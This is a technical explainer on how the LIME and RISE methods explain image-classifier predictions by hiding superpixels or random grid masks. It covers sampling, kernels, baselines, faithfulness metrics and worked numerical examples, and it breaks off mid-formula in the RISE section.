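# LIME superpixels and RISE random masks: how region size and number affect explanations of image classifiers

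## What is measured when parts of an image are hidden?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) explain a single prediction of an image classifier. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced RISE. Both methods repeatedly hide parts of the image, record how the classifier's output changes, and use those changes to compute an attribution map, which gives each pixel an importance score.

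An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns a probability for each class it can recognise, with the probabilities adding up to 1. For one photograph in the LIME paper, Google's Inception network returned 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". An explanation covers one class at a time, because the pixels that support "Labrador" may not be the ones that support "electric guitar". The class score is the probability of the class being explained.

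Many people who use a classifier can see only the scores it returns. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) points out that a proprietary model may not expose its gradients, the derivatives that measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Several well-known explanation methods need gradients or the network's internal layers. Hiding parts of an image only requires the user to submit the altered image and read the new score.

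### Why hiding a region tests its influence

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning behind hiding parts of an image to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect and attributes any difference in outcome to it. The paper counts 26 explanation methods that work this way, including LIME and RISE. If the class score is 0.9 with a region visible and 0.3 with it hidden, the region contributed 0.6 to the score, at least while the rest of the image was visible.

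A classifier needs a number at every pixel, so a hidden region has to be replaced with something, called the baseline. The baseline may be black, a flat grey, the average colour of the training images, a blurred copy of the region, or new content that an inpainting program fills in from the surroundings. The change in score therefore combines the loss of the region's evidence with whatever effect the baseline has. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of photograph on a plain canvas, which a classifier may label "balloon".

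No baseline is neutral for every classifier, either. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) filled regions with the average colour and tested two networks with the same architecture but different training. The confidence of one network dropped quickly, while the other still predicted the right class with most of the picture hidden, apparently because training on heavily altered images had made it ignore blank patches.

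### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether their network was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position as a heat map. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer of the network responded to lettering on the car, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee influence on its output, which is a good reason to test the output directly.

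In symbols, the importance of region i is

a_i = f(x) − f(x with region i hidden),

where f is the class score and x the image. The procedure is cheap by the standards of what came later. Petsiuk and colleagues, who used it for comparison, moved a square of 64 × 64 pixels in steps of 8 over images of 224 × 224, which comes to 21 × 21 = 441 queries if the square never leaves the image.

The sliding square can miss evidence that is duplicated elsewhere in the image. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided photographs into 7 × 7 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original class score when everything else was blurred or blacked out. In a picture of a goldfinch, they found several separate regions that were each enough for the network to classify the bird confidently. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations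 of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that in some images a small patch was enough to classify the object, but removing that patch did not lower the network's confidence. Such a patch is sufficient but not necessary, and the sliding square tests only for necessity.

Suppose a classifier gives an image of a bird a class score of 0.9 whenever at least one of the head and the wing is visible, and 0.1 when both are hidden. Covering only the head with a square leaves the wing visible, so the score stays at 0.9 and the head gets an importance of zero. The wing gets zero for the same reason, and the map is blank over the whole bird.

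Regions can instead be hidden in random combinations, with a separate coin toss for the head, the wing and a patch of background in each of many copies of the image. The average score is 0.9 among copies in which the head is visible, and also 0.9 among those in which the wing is visible. It is only 0.7 among those in which the background patch is visible, because a quarter of them have both the head and the wing hidden, which lowers the score to 0.1 (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7). The higher averages for the head and the wing show that they affect the score, which hiding one region at a time did not reveal.

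A user would sometimes want to know about the duplicate region. In a photograph that a network classified as "racket", Chockler and colleagues found three regions that were each sufficient for that classification. Two overlapped the racket, and the third was part of the player's shorts. The shorts alone gave a class score of 0.25, slightly higher than the score of about 0.23 for each of the other two regions.

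### Five steps

Nearly everything that followed the grey square keeps its outline and changes the parts. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, break the procedure into five steps:

1. Divide the image into d regions.
2. Draw masks, each of which assigns every region to "keep" or "hide".
3. Hide: multiply the image by the mask, an array with 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where the baseline replaces it. Values in between fade the pixel.
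4. Query the classifier with each masked image and record the class score.
5. Compute an importance score for each region or pixel from the pairs of masks and class scores.

LIME divides the image into superpixels (groups of neighbouring pixels of similar colour) and greys out random subsets of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which superpixels are visible, and uses each superpixel's weight in that model as its importance. RISE draws random on–off patterns on a coarse square grid and enlarges them into soft-edged masks. Each pixel's importance is the average of the masked images' class scores, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each image. The sample budget, N, is the number of masked images sent to the classifier for one explanation.

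LIME and RISE differ in their regions, their masks and their final calculation, so comparing the methods as originally released does not show which of these caused a difference in their results.

### A map can look right and be wrong

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what changes the classifier's output, regardless of what a human would expect to see. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a classifier that identifies a car from the road beneath it. For that classifier, a map that highlighted exactly the car would look right to people but would be unfaithful.

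Ribeiro and colleagues built such a classifier on purpose. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, so an explanation that outlined the animal would have hidden what the classifier relied on. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

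Three other properties are easy to confuse with faithfulness. The first, local fidelity, applies only to LIME, because it measures how well LIME's linear model predicts the classifier's scores on masked images. The usual measure is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average score. A map can be useless even when local fidelity is high. If the entire image is one region, there are only two possible class scores, one with the image visible and one with it hidden. A straight line passes through both, so R² is 1, but the map doesn't show where in the image the evidence lies.

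Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that belong to the evidence the classifier uses. In the car example that evidence is the road, so a perfect outline of the car has a precision of zero, although it would score full marks against a box that a person had drawn around the car. Precision is hard to measure on ordinary photographs because nobody knows which pixels the classifier uses. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided this problem in *FunnyBirds* by using artificial images of birds, from which they could remove a single part and compare the classifier's outputs. A map with high precision can still be incomplete, since highlighting only one corner of the snow would be perfectly precise.

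Stability is agreement between explanations from repeated runs with different random masks. Chockler and colleagues mention earlier work that reran LIME in the hope of getting a different explanation each time, which suggests that its explanations are not very stable. For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues report that benchmark results hardly changed over three runs. This is better evidence for the stability of the benchmark results than of any one map, because an average over a whole dataset can stay the same while individual maps vary. Stability is also of little use alone, since a program that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable.

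### Deletion, insertion and SRG

Comparing the faithfulness of explanation methods requires a numerical measure, and Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and tracks the class score. If the importance map ranks the pixels the classifier relies on highly, the score drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts with a fully hidden image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the score rise early and the area is large.

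In this example, an image has four equal regions, which a map has ranked from most to least important. The baseline is grey throughout, and the class scores are invented.

| Share of pixels removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score, deletion | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Class score, insertion | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each of the four steps is 0.25 wide, and its area is that width times the average of the scores at its two ends. For deletion the averages are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, so the total area is 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25. For insertion they are 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so the total area is 0.25 × 2.6 = 0.65. A map that ranked the same regions in the opposite order would get a much worse deletion score of 0.65.

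In their experiments, Petsiuk and colleagues used a flat colour for deletion but started insertion from a blurred image to avoid creating shapes with sharp edges. Both scores come from damaged images, so they have the same problem with baselines.

Blücher and colleagues proposed the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) to reduce that dependence. It is the area under the curve when the least important pixels disappear first minus the area when the most important disappear first. In this example, the SRG is 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40. A random ranking scores zero on average.

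Two studies found that hiding regions one at a time scored worse than hiding them in combinations. Pihlgren and Främling explained predictions for 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, using three networks and about 49 regions per image. Hiding regions singly gave an average SRG of 13.3%, while several thousand random masks gave about 26%, whether the final calculation was LIME's or RISE's. Blücher and colleagues, with 25 regions and inpainting as the baseline, measured 0.33 for single removal and 0.47 for Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of the others. The set-ups differ too much for the absolute figures to be compared between studies.

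Some of that gain comes from using more queries. When Pihlgren and Främling limited random masks to 50 queries, about as many as single removal needs, RISE's averaging scored 16.0%, a modest improvement over hiding one region at a time. LIME's linear model scored only 6.8%, about half as much as single removal. It had to estimate some 49 weights and a constant from 50 class scores, which left almost no spare data to average out the noise. With 400 masks, LIME scored 24.1%, slightly ahead of RISE's 22.9%.

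## How does LIME score superpixels?

LIME needs many masks because it estimates a weight for every superpixel at once. These are the weights of a small linear model that approximates the classifier on masked versions of one image. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method in general terms that also cover text, and left several choices open for images. LIME's Python package specifies those choices, and some of its defaults differ from the paper.

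### From pixels to switches

LIME first divides the image into d superpixels, and the paper allows any standard algorithm for this. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) found that the parts LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm.

LIME represents a masked image as a binary vector z = (z_1, …, z_d), where d is the number of superpixels and z_j is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is greyed out. The original image is the vector of all ones. Ribeiro and colleagues call this vector the interpretable representation, because a person can make sense of "the head is missing" but not of a change in some of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image.

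To query the classifier, LIME has to turn the switches back into an image. If x is the original image and b the baseline, a pixel u in superpixel j of the masked image x_z has the value

x_z(u) = z_j · x(u) + (1 − z_j) · b(u).

There are 2^d possible vectors, or about 10¹⁸ for 60 superpixels, so LIME can only query a sample of them. The paper's rule first picks how many superpixels stay visible, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones at random. The resulting images range from almost intact to almost entirely grey.

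### Fitting a linear model near the image

The linear model predicts the class score from the switches:

g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_d z_d.

No straight-line formula will match a deep network on every possible image. Ribeiro and colleagues only ask it to match near the image in question, so they give each masked image a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. The function that sets these weights is the locality kernel,

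π(z) = exp(−D(x, x_z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ the width of the kernel. For images the paper suggests the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. The original image has weight 1, an image at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has only 0.02.

LIME looks for the w_j that minimise the weighted squared loss, summed over the sampled masks:

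L = Σ π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))².

An error of 0.1 on an image with weight 1 costs as much as an error of 0.2 on an image with weight 0.25.

Sixty weights are too many for a person to take in, so LIME allows at most K of them to be nonzero. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K superpixels with the Lasso, because finding the best set would require comparing every possible one, and there are about 75 billion ways to choose 10 superpixels from 60. The Lasso is a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. A large enough penalty sets every weight to zero. As LIME reduces the penalty, superpixels gain nonzero weights a few at a time, and LIME stops when K superpixels have them. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected superpixels, so LIME discards those values and refits the K weights by weighted least squares, without a penalty.

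Inception labelled the photograph "electric guitar", but the guitar was acoustic. With K = 10, LIME's explanation for that label highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake easier to understand. Explaining an Inception prediction took around ten minutes.

### Head, body and grass

Suppose a photograph of a dog has three superpixels: head, body and grass. Each can be visible or hidden, which gives only eight possible masks, so there is no need to sample. In the table below, 110 means the head and body are visible and the grass is hidden. The class scores for "dog" are invented.

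| Mask | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Linear model | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

If all eight masks count equally, least squares has a simple solution. The weight of a superpixel is the average score when it is visible minus the average score when it is hidden:

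- head: 0.775 − 0.225 = 0.55
- body: 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25
- grass: 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05

The constant w_0 is 0.075, the model's prediction for a fully hidden image.

Each prediction in the bottom row is off by 0.025, so the squared errors add up to 8 × 0.025² = 0.005. The squared differences between the class scores and their average of 0.5 add up to 0.74, so R² is 1 − 0.005/0.74, or about 0.99. The small error comes from an interaction between the head and the body. Showing the body raises the score by 0.20 when the head is visible and by 0.30 when it isn't, but the linear model gives the body a single weight of 0.25.

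A superpixel's weight is thus the average change in the class score from showing it, taken over the masks in the sample. An introductory post in the LIME code repository uses weights to predict the score after words are removed. A text classifier gave a document a probability of 0.57 for "atheism", and two words had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both should leave about 0.31. In the dog example, the same method predicts that hiding the body will lower the score by 0.25, but the true drop from the original image is 0.20.

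If K were 2, the Lasso would keep the head and the body and drop the grass. The two remaining weights would stay at 0.55 and 0.25, and R² would fall from 0.993 to 0.986.

When LIME turns the weights into an attribution map, every pixel in the head gets the same value, 0.55. The eyes and the ears belong to one superpixel, so every mask either shows both or hides both. The eight class scores would be the same whether the classifier relied on the eyes, the ears or both, and taking more samples could not distinguish these cases. The value also applies to the superpixel as a whole, so a large superpixel and a small one with equal weights look equally important in the map, although each pixel of the large one may contribute far less.

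### What the package does by default

In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analysed the LIME package with its default settings. Their description matches the settings listed in the package's documentation in June 2026.

| Step | Paper | Package |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels | Any standard algorithm | Quickshift |
| Baseline | Grey | Average colour of each superpixel |
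| Masks | Every number of visible superpixels equally likely | Each superpixel visible with probability 0.5 |
| Sample budget | Not stated for images | 1,000 |
| Distance | L2 between images | Cosine between masks, kernel width 0.25 |
| Fit | Lasso picks K, then least squares | Ridge regression on all superpixels |
| Display | Superpixels with positive weight, up to K | Five largest positive weights |

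Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It finds the regions where these points are densest and groups the pixels belonging to each region into a superpixel. The number of superpixels depends on the image and the algorithm's settings, and averaged about 60 on the ImageNet photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui used.

Using a superpixel's average colour as the baseline can hide evidence. If the superpixel is nearly uniform, the replacement hardly alters it, and Garreau and Mardaoui warn that its weight may then be close to zero even when the region is important. Smooth white snow, for example, would still look white after LIME had "hidden" it, so with this setting LIME might not have revealed that the classifier recognised wolves by snow.

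Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the dog example, with eight masks of equal weight and the package's penalty of 1, it would shrink the head's weight from 0.55 to 0.37 (assuming no penalty on the constant). With 1,000 masks spread in the same way, the shrinkage would be less than half a per cent, which is why Garreau and Mardaoui could ignore the penalty in their analysis. Unlike the Lasso, ridge regression doesn't set weights to zero, and the package's default limit of 100,000 superpixels never takes effect on an ordinary image. All superpixels therefore receive a weight, and the package picks five only when it displays the explanation. It shows superpixels that count against the class only if the user asks for them.

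The new distance and the new sampling rule matter more, because together they change what "local" means. The package compares masks instead of images. If k of the d superpixels are visible, the cosine distance to the original is 1 − √(k/d), and the kernel becomes

π(z) = exp(−(1 − √(k/d))² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.25.

The weight depends only on how many superpixels are visible, so hiding a large, vivid region lowers it as much as hiding a small, dull one. The weight is 0.87 when three quarters of the superpixels are visible, 0.50 when half are, and 0.14 when a quarter are.

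In the dog example, this kernel would change the weights to about 0.52 for the head, 0.22 for the body and 0.05 for the grass. Hiding one region of the original at a time gives drops of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05, so the new weights lie between these drops and the equal-weight results. As the kernel narrowed further, the weights would approach the one-at-a-time drops, and LIME would handle duplicated evidence as poorly as the sliding grey square does.

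With many superpixels, however, the kernel gives most masks similar weights, because most masks show about half of the superpixels. When each of 100 superpixels is visible with probability 0.5, about 96% of the masks show between 40 and 60 of them, and the weights of these masks all lie between 0.34 and 0.67. Only about one mask in 25,000 shows 70 or more, so a run of 1,000 usually contains none. Under the paper's rule, about 31% of masks would show that many. By default, therefore, a LIME explanation of a finely divided photograph mostly describes how the classifier behaves when about half of the picture is missing. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, point out that almost no sample is close to the original image in this case, and propose a sampling scheme that restores the even spread in the number of visible superpixels.

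Other tools built on the same package have their own settings. DIANNA's *lime_image* wrapper uses 5,000 samples and a kernel width of 25. If the wrapper keeps the package's cosine distance, which never exceeds 1 between masks, all weights are above 0.999 and the kernel has no practical effect. Anyone who reports using "LIME with default settings" therefore needs to name the software.

### The explanation with unlimited masks

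Ribeiro and colleagues tested numerically whether LIME finds the evidence a classifier uses, but only on text. They trained classifiers that relied on at most 10 words in any book or DVD review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui derived mathematically what LIME would return without sampling noise.

Their main theorem concerns LIME without the ridge penalty, for any classifier whose scores stay within fixed bounds. As N grows, the weights settle on fixed values, the limit explanation, which depends on the classifier, the image, the superpixels, the baseline and the kernel width. To bring the error below ε with high probability, it is enough for N to be of the order of

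d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) / ε²,

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. With 60 superpixels and ν = 0.25, the first two factors alone multiply to about 10⁴⁰, so the theorem offers no practical guidance on how many masks to use. It is a worst-case bound, and Garreau and Mardaoui say themselves that it is poor for large d or small ν. In their experiments on simple classifiers, 1,000 masks gave weights close to the predicted ones.

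The formula for the limit is more useful than the bound. It is complicated in general but becomes simple for a very wide kernel, where all masks count equally:

w_j = 2 · (average score when superpixel j is visible − average score over all masks).

Because each superpixel is visible half the time, this equals the average score with superpixel j visible minus the average with it hidden. For the dog's head, it gives 2 × (0.775 − 0.5) = 0.55, as before.

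The limit explanation is also linear in the classifier. If a system averages the outputs of two networks, its explanation is the average of the two networks' explanations, provided the superpixels and masks are the same.

Garreau and Mardaoui then applied the theory to a simple classifier for which the right answer is obvious. It returns 1 if all the pixels of a fixed shape are bright, and 0 otherwise. With black as the baseline, and a shape that lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape spreads over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1), which is 0.5 for two superpixels and 0.25 for three. These superpixels still stand out equally from the rest, but their total weight falls from 1 for two to 0.75 for three and 0.5 for four, because random masks rarely show all the pieces of the shape together.

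### Likeness to integrated gradients

The second classifier that Garreau and Mardaoui solved exactly is linear in the pixels. It multiplies each pixel value x(u) by a coefficient λ(u) and adds up the results. The limit weight of a superpixel is then the sum, over its pixels, of

λ(u) · (x(u) − b(u)),

whatever the kernel width. In one of their tests on a handwritten digit, a superpixel in the lower right corner had large coefficients but received a weight of zero. Its pixels were already black, and so was the baseline, so hiding it changed nothing.

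A deep network isn't linear, but for a smooth one a suitable average of its gradients can play the part of λ. The gradient at a single image is a bad choice, because it can be close to zero when the network is already confident. Integrated gradients, an explanation method for networks whose gradients are available, avoids this by following a straight path from the baseline to the image, fading in all the pixels at once. It averages each pixel's gradient along the path and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

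IG(u) = (x(u) − b(u)) · average gradient at u along the path.

Substituting the average gradient for λ(u) in the linear result suggests that a LIME weight should resemble the sum of IG(u) over the superpixel.

Garreau and Mardaoui compared the two lists of top five superpixels on 1,000 images for each network. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share three of their five superpixels have an index of 0.43, and random lists would have an index of about 0.05. For small images from CIFAR-10, the index was 0.99 with a network of one hidden layer and fell to 0.71 with 12 layers. For ImageNet photographs, it was 0.43 with MobileNetV2, 0.42 with DenseNet121 and 0.35 with InceptionV3.

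LIME and integrated gradients are therefore only loosely similar for the large networks that people most want to explain, and their values differed considerably even where the lists agreed. They are not similar for a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, because its output changes in jumps. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients returns zero for every pixel, while LIME can still find an effect. Where gradients are available, the approximation takes much less computation, with 20 gradient evaluations instead of 1,000 queries. Garreau and Mardaoui did not test which explanation was more faithful.

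### What superpixels and straight lines cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of LIME. One is that LIME describes an image only by which superpixels are present or absent, so it cannot describe a tint that covers the whole image, such as the one that leads a classifier to label sepia-toned photographs "retro". Suppose the classifier's score falls in proportion to the area that LIME greys out. If the superpixels were equal in size, they would all get the same weight, and the map would be uniform. The package's default baseline instead fills each hidden superpixel with its average colour, which is still sepia, so the score might hardly change and every weight would be close to zero. In neither case would the user learn that the classifier was responding to the colour.

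The other limit is that LIME fits a linear model, and if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the image, there may be no faithful linear explanation. One example is the bird whose class score stayed at 0.9 unless both the head and the wing were hidden. If all masks count equally, LIME gives the head and the wing a weight of 0.4 each, with a constant of 0.3. For the intact bird, the linear model predicts 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. It also predicts that the score drops by 0.4 when only the head is hidden, but the score stays at 0.9.

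Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the sampled masks and showing the result to the user. The package computes R² for this purpose. With the locality kernel included,

R² = 1 − Σ π(z)(f(x_z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z)(f(x_z) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the weighted average score. For the bird, R² is 0.67, against 0.99 for the dog, so it does give some warning that the parts interact. The package's fitting routine also returns the model's prediction for the original image, and comparing 1.1 with the true 0.9 would give another.

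A high R² does not rule out the problem with the sepia tint. In the version where the score falls with the greyed-out area, the linear model fits perfectly and R² is 1. R² measures only how well switching superpixels on and off predicts the score, not whether superpixels were the right thing to switch.

A low R² doesn't prove that the map is wrong. For the bright-shape classifier, with a wide kernel and unlimited masks, R² is p/(2^p − 1), where p is the number of superpixels the shape covers. If the shape covers five, R² is 5/31, or about 0.16, yet the map still picks out the five superpixels that matter and gives zero to the rest. At such a low R², though, the user can't trust the map to predict how far the score will fall when one of the five disappears.

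R² can also be too high, because LIME calculates it on the same masks it used for the fit. In an extreme case, Pihlgren and Främling's test with 50 masks, the linear model could usually match all 50 class scores exactly if it had no ridge penalty, so R² would be 1 despite the poor maps. Computing R² on new masks would reveal this kind of overfitting, but it would require some extra queries.

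## How does RISE score pixels?

RISE only averages class scores. It doesn't fit a model, so it has no weights to estimate and no R² to report. Petsiuk and colleagues explain in the notes to their code that a mask keeping important parts of the image gets a higher class score and therefore counts for more in the final map.

### The average when a pixel is visible

Let M be a random mask, with M(u) = 1 if pixel u is visible and M(u) = 0 if it is hidden, and let x ⊙ M be the image x multiplied by the mask, pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel u as

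S(u) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1 ],

which is the expected class score given that u is visible.

Taken literally, this would call for a separate batch of masks for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. A little algebra turns the definition into a sum that serves all pixels at once. Written out over every possible mask m, the expectation is

S(u) = Σ f(x ⊙ m) · P(M = m | M(u) = 1).

The conditional probability is P(M = m and M(u) = 1) divided by P(M(u) = 1). For a mask that shows u, the numerator is just P(M = m). For a mask that hides u it is zero. Since m(u) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, m(u) · P(M = m) covers both. The denominator is the probability that a 0-or-1 variable equals 1, which is the same as its expected value, E[M(u)]. So

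S(u) = (1 / E[M(u)]) · Σ f(x ⊙ m) · m(u) · P(M = m).

The class score f(x ⊙ m) does not depend on the pixel u, so the whole map is a sum of masks, each multiplied by the class score it produced.

RISE draws N masks at random and estimates the sum from the sample:

Ŝ(u) = (1 / (N · E[M(u)])) · Σ f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(u).

If every region has keep probability p, then E[M(u)] = p.

In the dog example, the four masks that show the head have class scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.65, which sum to 3.10. With each of the eight masks used once and p = 0.5, the head's RISE score is 3.10 / (8 × 0.5) = 0.775. The same calculation gives 0.625 for the body and 0.525 for the grass. The averages that showed the bird's duplicated evidence (0.9 for the head and the wing, 0.7 for the background patch) are also RISE scores.

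RISE can use the same masked images to explain every class, because the classifier returns probabilities for all classes each time. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, the classifier ResNet50 also predicted "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

### From a 7 × 7 grid to a soft mask

The derivation holds for any way of drawing binary masks. The simplest way would be to toss a coin for every pixel, but Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to. First, slight changes to scattered pixels can greatly change a classifier's output in ways that have little to do with what the picture shows, as in adversarial attacks. Second, there would be 2^50,176 possible masks, and a larger set of masks requires more samples for a good estimate. Coin-toss masks would also almost never hide the dog's head, because in a block of 32 × 32 pixels, nearly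 every mask would show about half of the 1,024 pixels, evenly scattered.

RISE instead starts from a grid of 7 × 7 cells and makes each cell visible with probability 0.5. There are 2^49 possible patterns, or about 560 trillion. A few thousand samples cover only a tiny fraction of these, but each cell is visible in about half of the samples, which is enough for the average. About 95% of the patterns show between 18 and 31 of the 49 cells. Like the LIME package with many superpixels, RISE therefore mostly tests the classifier on images that are about half hidden.

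RISE then enlarges the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest cells. The mask therefore falls gradually from 1 to 0 between the centre of a visible cell and the centre of a hidden neighbour. Petsiuk and colleagues chose bilinear interpolation because it adds no sharp edges to the masked image and makes the final map smooth. A drawback is that the amount of blur depends entirely on cell size, as Sakowicz (2022) points out in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*. His variant of RISE uses a Gaussian blur, whose strength the user can set separately.

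RISE then cuts a 224 × 224 window out of the enlarged mask, starting at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction. The enlarged mask is 256 pixels wide to leave room for this shift. Petsiuk and colleagues say only that the shift allows "more flexible masking". When Sakowicz left it out, the lines of the grid were still recognisable in the finished map, even with soft edges, because the boundaries between cells fell in the same places in every mask.

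The paper gives the cell size as 32 pixels, but stretching seven cells over 256 pixels makes each about 37 pixels wide. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* adds a border of mirrored cells before enlarging the grid, but its cells are also 37 pixels wide.

Finally, RISE multiplies the image by the mask. Petsiuk and colleagues describe this as dimming pixels to zero, but what zero looks like depends on whether the software applies the mask before or after preprocessing. Most ImageNet classifiers expect an image with the average colour of the training photographs subtracted. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that if the mask is applied after this subtraction, the zero baseline is that average colour, a dull grey. Facebook's code masks whatever array the user supplies, normally a preprocessed one. DIANNA's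 *Source code for rise_image* masks first and preprocesses afterwards, so with ordinary pixel values its hidden areas are black. Two programs can therefore run RISE with the same grid and N but different baselines.

### How many masks?

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. They chose these numbers empirically and give no rule for other classifiers. They acknowledge that RISE is computationally heavy, and both numbers are well above the 1,000 queries the LIME package makes by default.

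Most software keeps close to these settings. Facebook's code uses 8,000 masks by default and DEEL's Xplique library uses 4,000, both with a 7 × 7 grid and p = 0.5. DIANNA uses only 1,000 masks, on an 8 × 8 grid, and chooses p automatically. It tries nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 with 100 masks each, and keeps the one for which the class scores vary most. This is sensible because masks that all produce the same score carry no information. However, the code takes the largest variation over all classes, so a class the user isn't asking about can determine p. The search adds 900 queries to the 1,000.

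An extreme p is risky on a coarse grid because some masks will hide everything or nothing. Sakowicz calculates that with 3 × 3 cells and p = 0.1, about 38% of masks hide the entire image. A fully hidden image adds nothing to any pixel's score, and a fully visible one adds the same amount to every pixel's score, so neither helps locate the evidence. With 7 × 7 cells and p = 0.5, the chance that a mask hides everything or nothing is about 4 in 10¹⁵.

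### Why the grass scores 0.525

The grass in the dog example barely affects the classifier, yet its score of 0.525 is more than two thirds of the head's. Half of the masks that show the grass also show the head, which raises the class score in those images regardless of the grass. A fourth region with no effect, such as a strip of sky, would score exactly 0.5, the average class score over all masks. A region that lowers the class score would score below 0.5.

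The zero point of a RISE map is therefore the average class score over the masked images, which varies with the input image. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) reports two maps for traffic signs that the network had classified correctly. Scores ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 in one map and from 0.375 to 0.550 in the other, so the least important pixel of the second sign scored 16 times as high as the most important pixel of the first. This is probably because the network rarely recognised the first sign once half of it was hidden, which affects all its pixels alike. No fixed threshold can separate important from unimportant pixels in both maps, and only differences within a map are meaningful.

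Implementations also scale the scores differently. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies RISE with 4,000 masks and an 8 × 8 grid to images of manufactured products, leaves out E[M] and divides only by N, as does Facebook's code. With p = 0.5, this halves every score without changing the order of the pixels. Facebook's code also passes each network output through a sigmoid function, which can change the order. The sigmoid converts each output to a number between 0 and 1 without regard to the other classes, so if the network returns raw outputs, the result is not the class probability that Petsiuk and colleagues used.

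Hatakeyama and colleagues move the zero point by subtracting the average score when the pixel is hidden:

S′(u) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 1 ] − E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(u) = 0 ].

For the dog, this gives the same numbers as LIME's equal-weight fit, such as 0.55 for the head. The strip of sky would get zero. When every combination of regions is equally likely, game theory calls such a difference a Banzhaf value, which was originally used to measure the power of individual voters. Covert and colleagues observe that RISE computes only the first term of this difference.

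In photographs that ResNet50 had classified as "drum" and "suit", the subtraction brought the background scores close to zero. It also gave negative scores to areas near a heart-shaped weight and a necktie. The original maps had not distinguished these areas from irrelevant ones. XAITK, another explanation library, makes this correction by default.

The correction makes a map easier to read, but it doesn't alter the ranking. Hatakeyama and colleagues estimate S′ by replacing M_i(u)/p in the RISE formula with (M_i(u) − p) / (p(1 − p)). Rearranging this gives

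Ŝ′(u) = (Ŝ(u) − f̄) / (1 − p),

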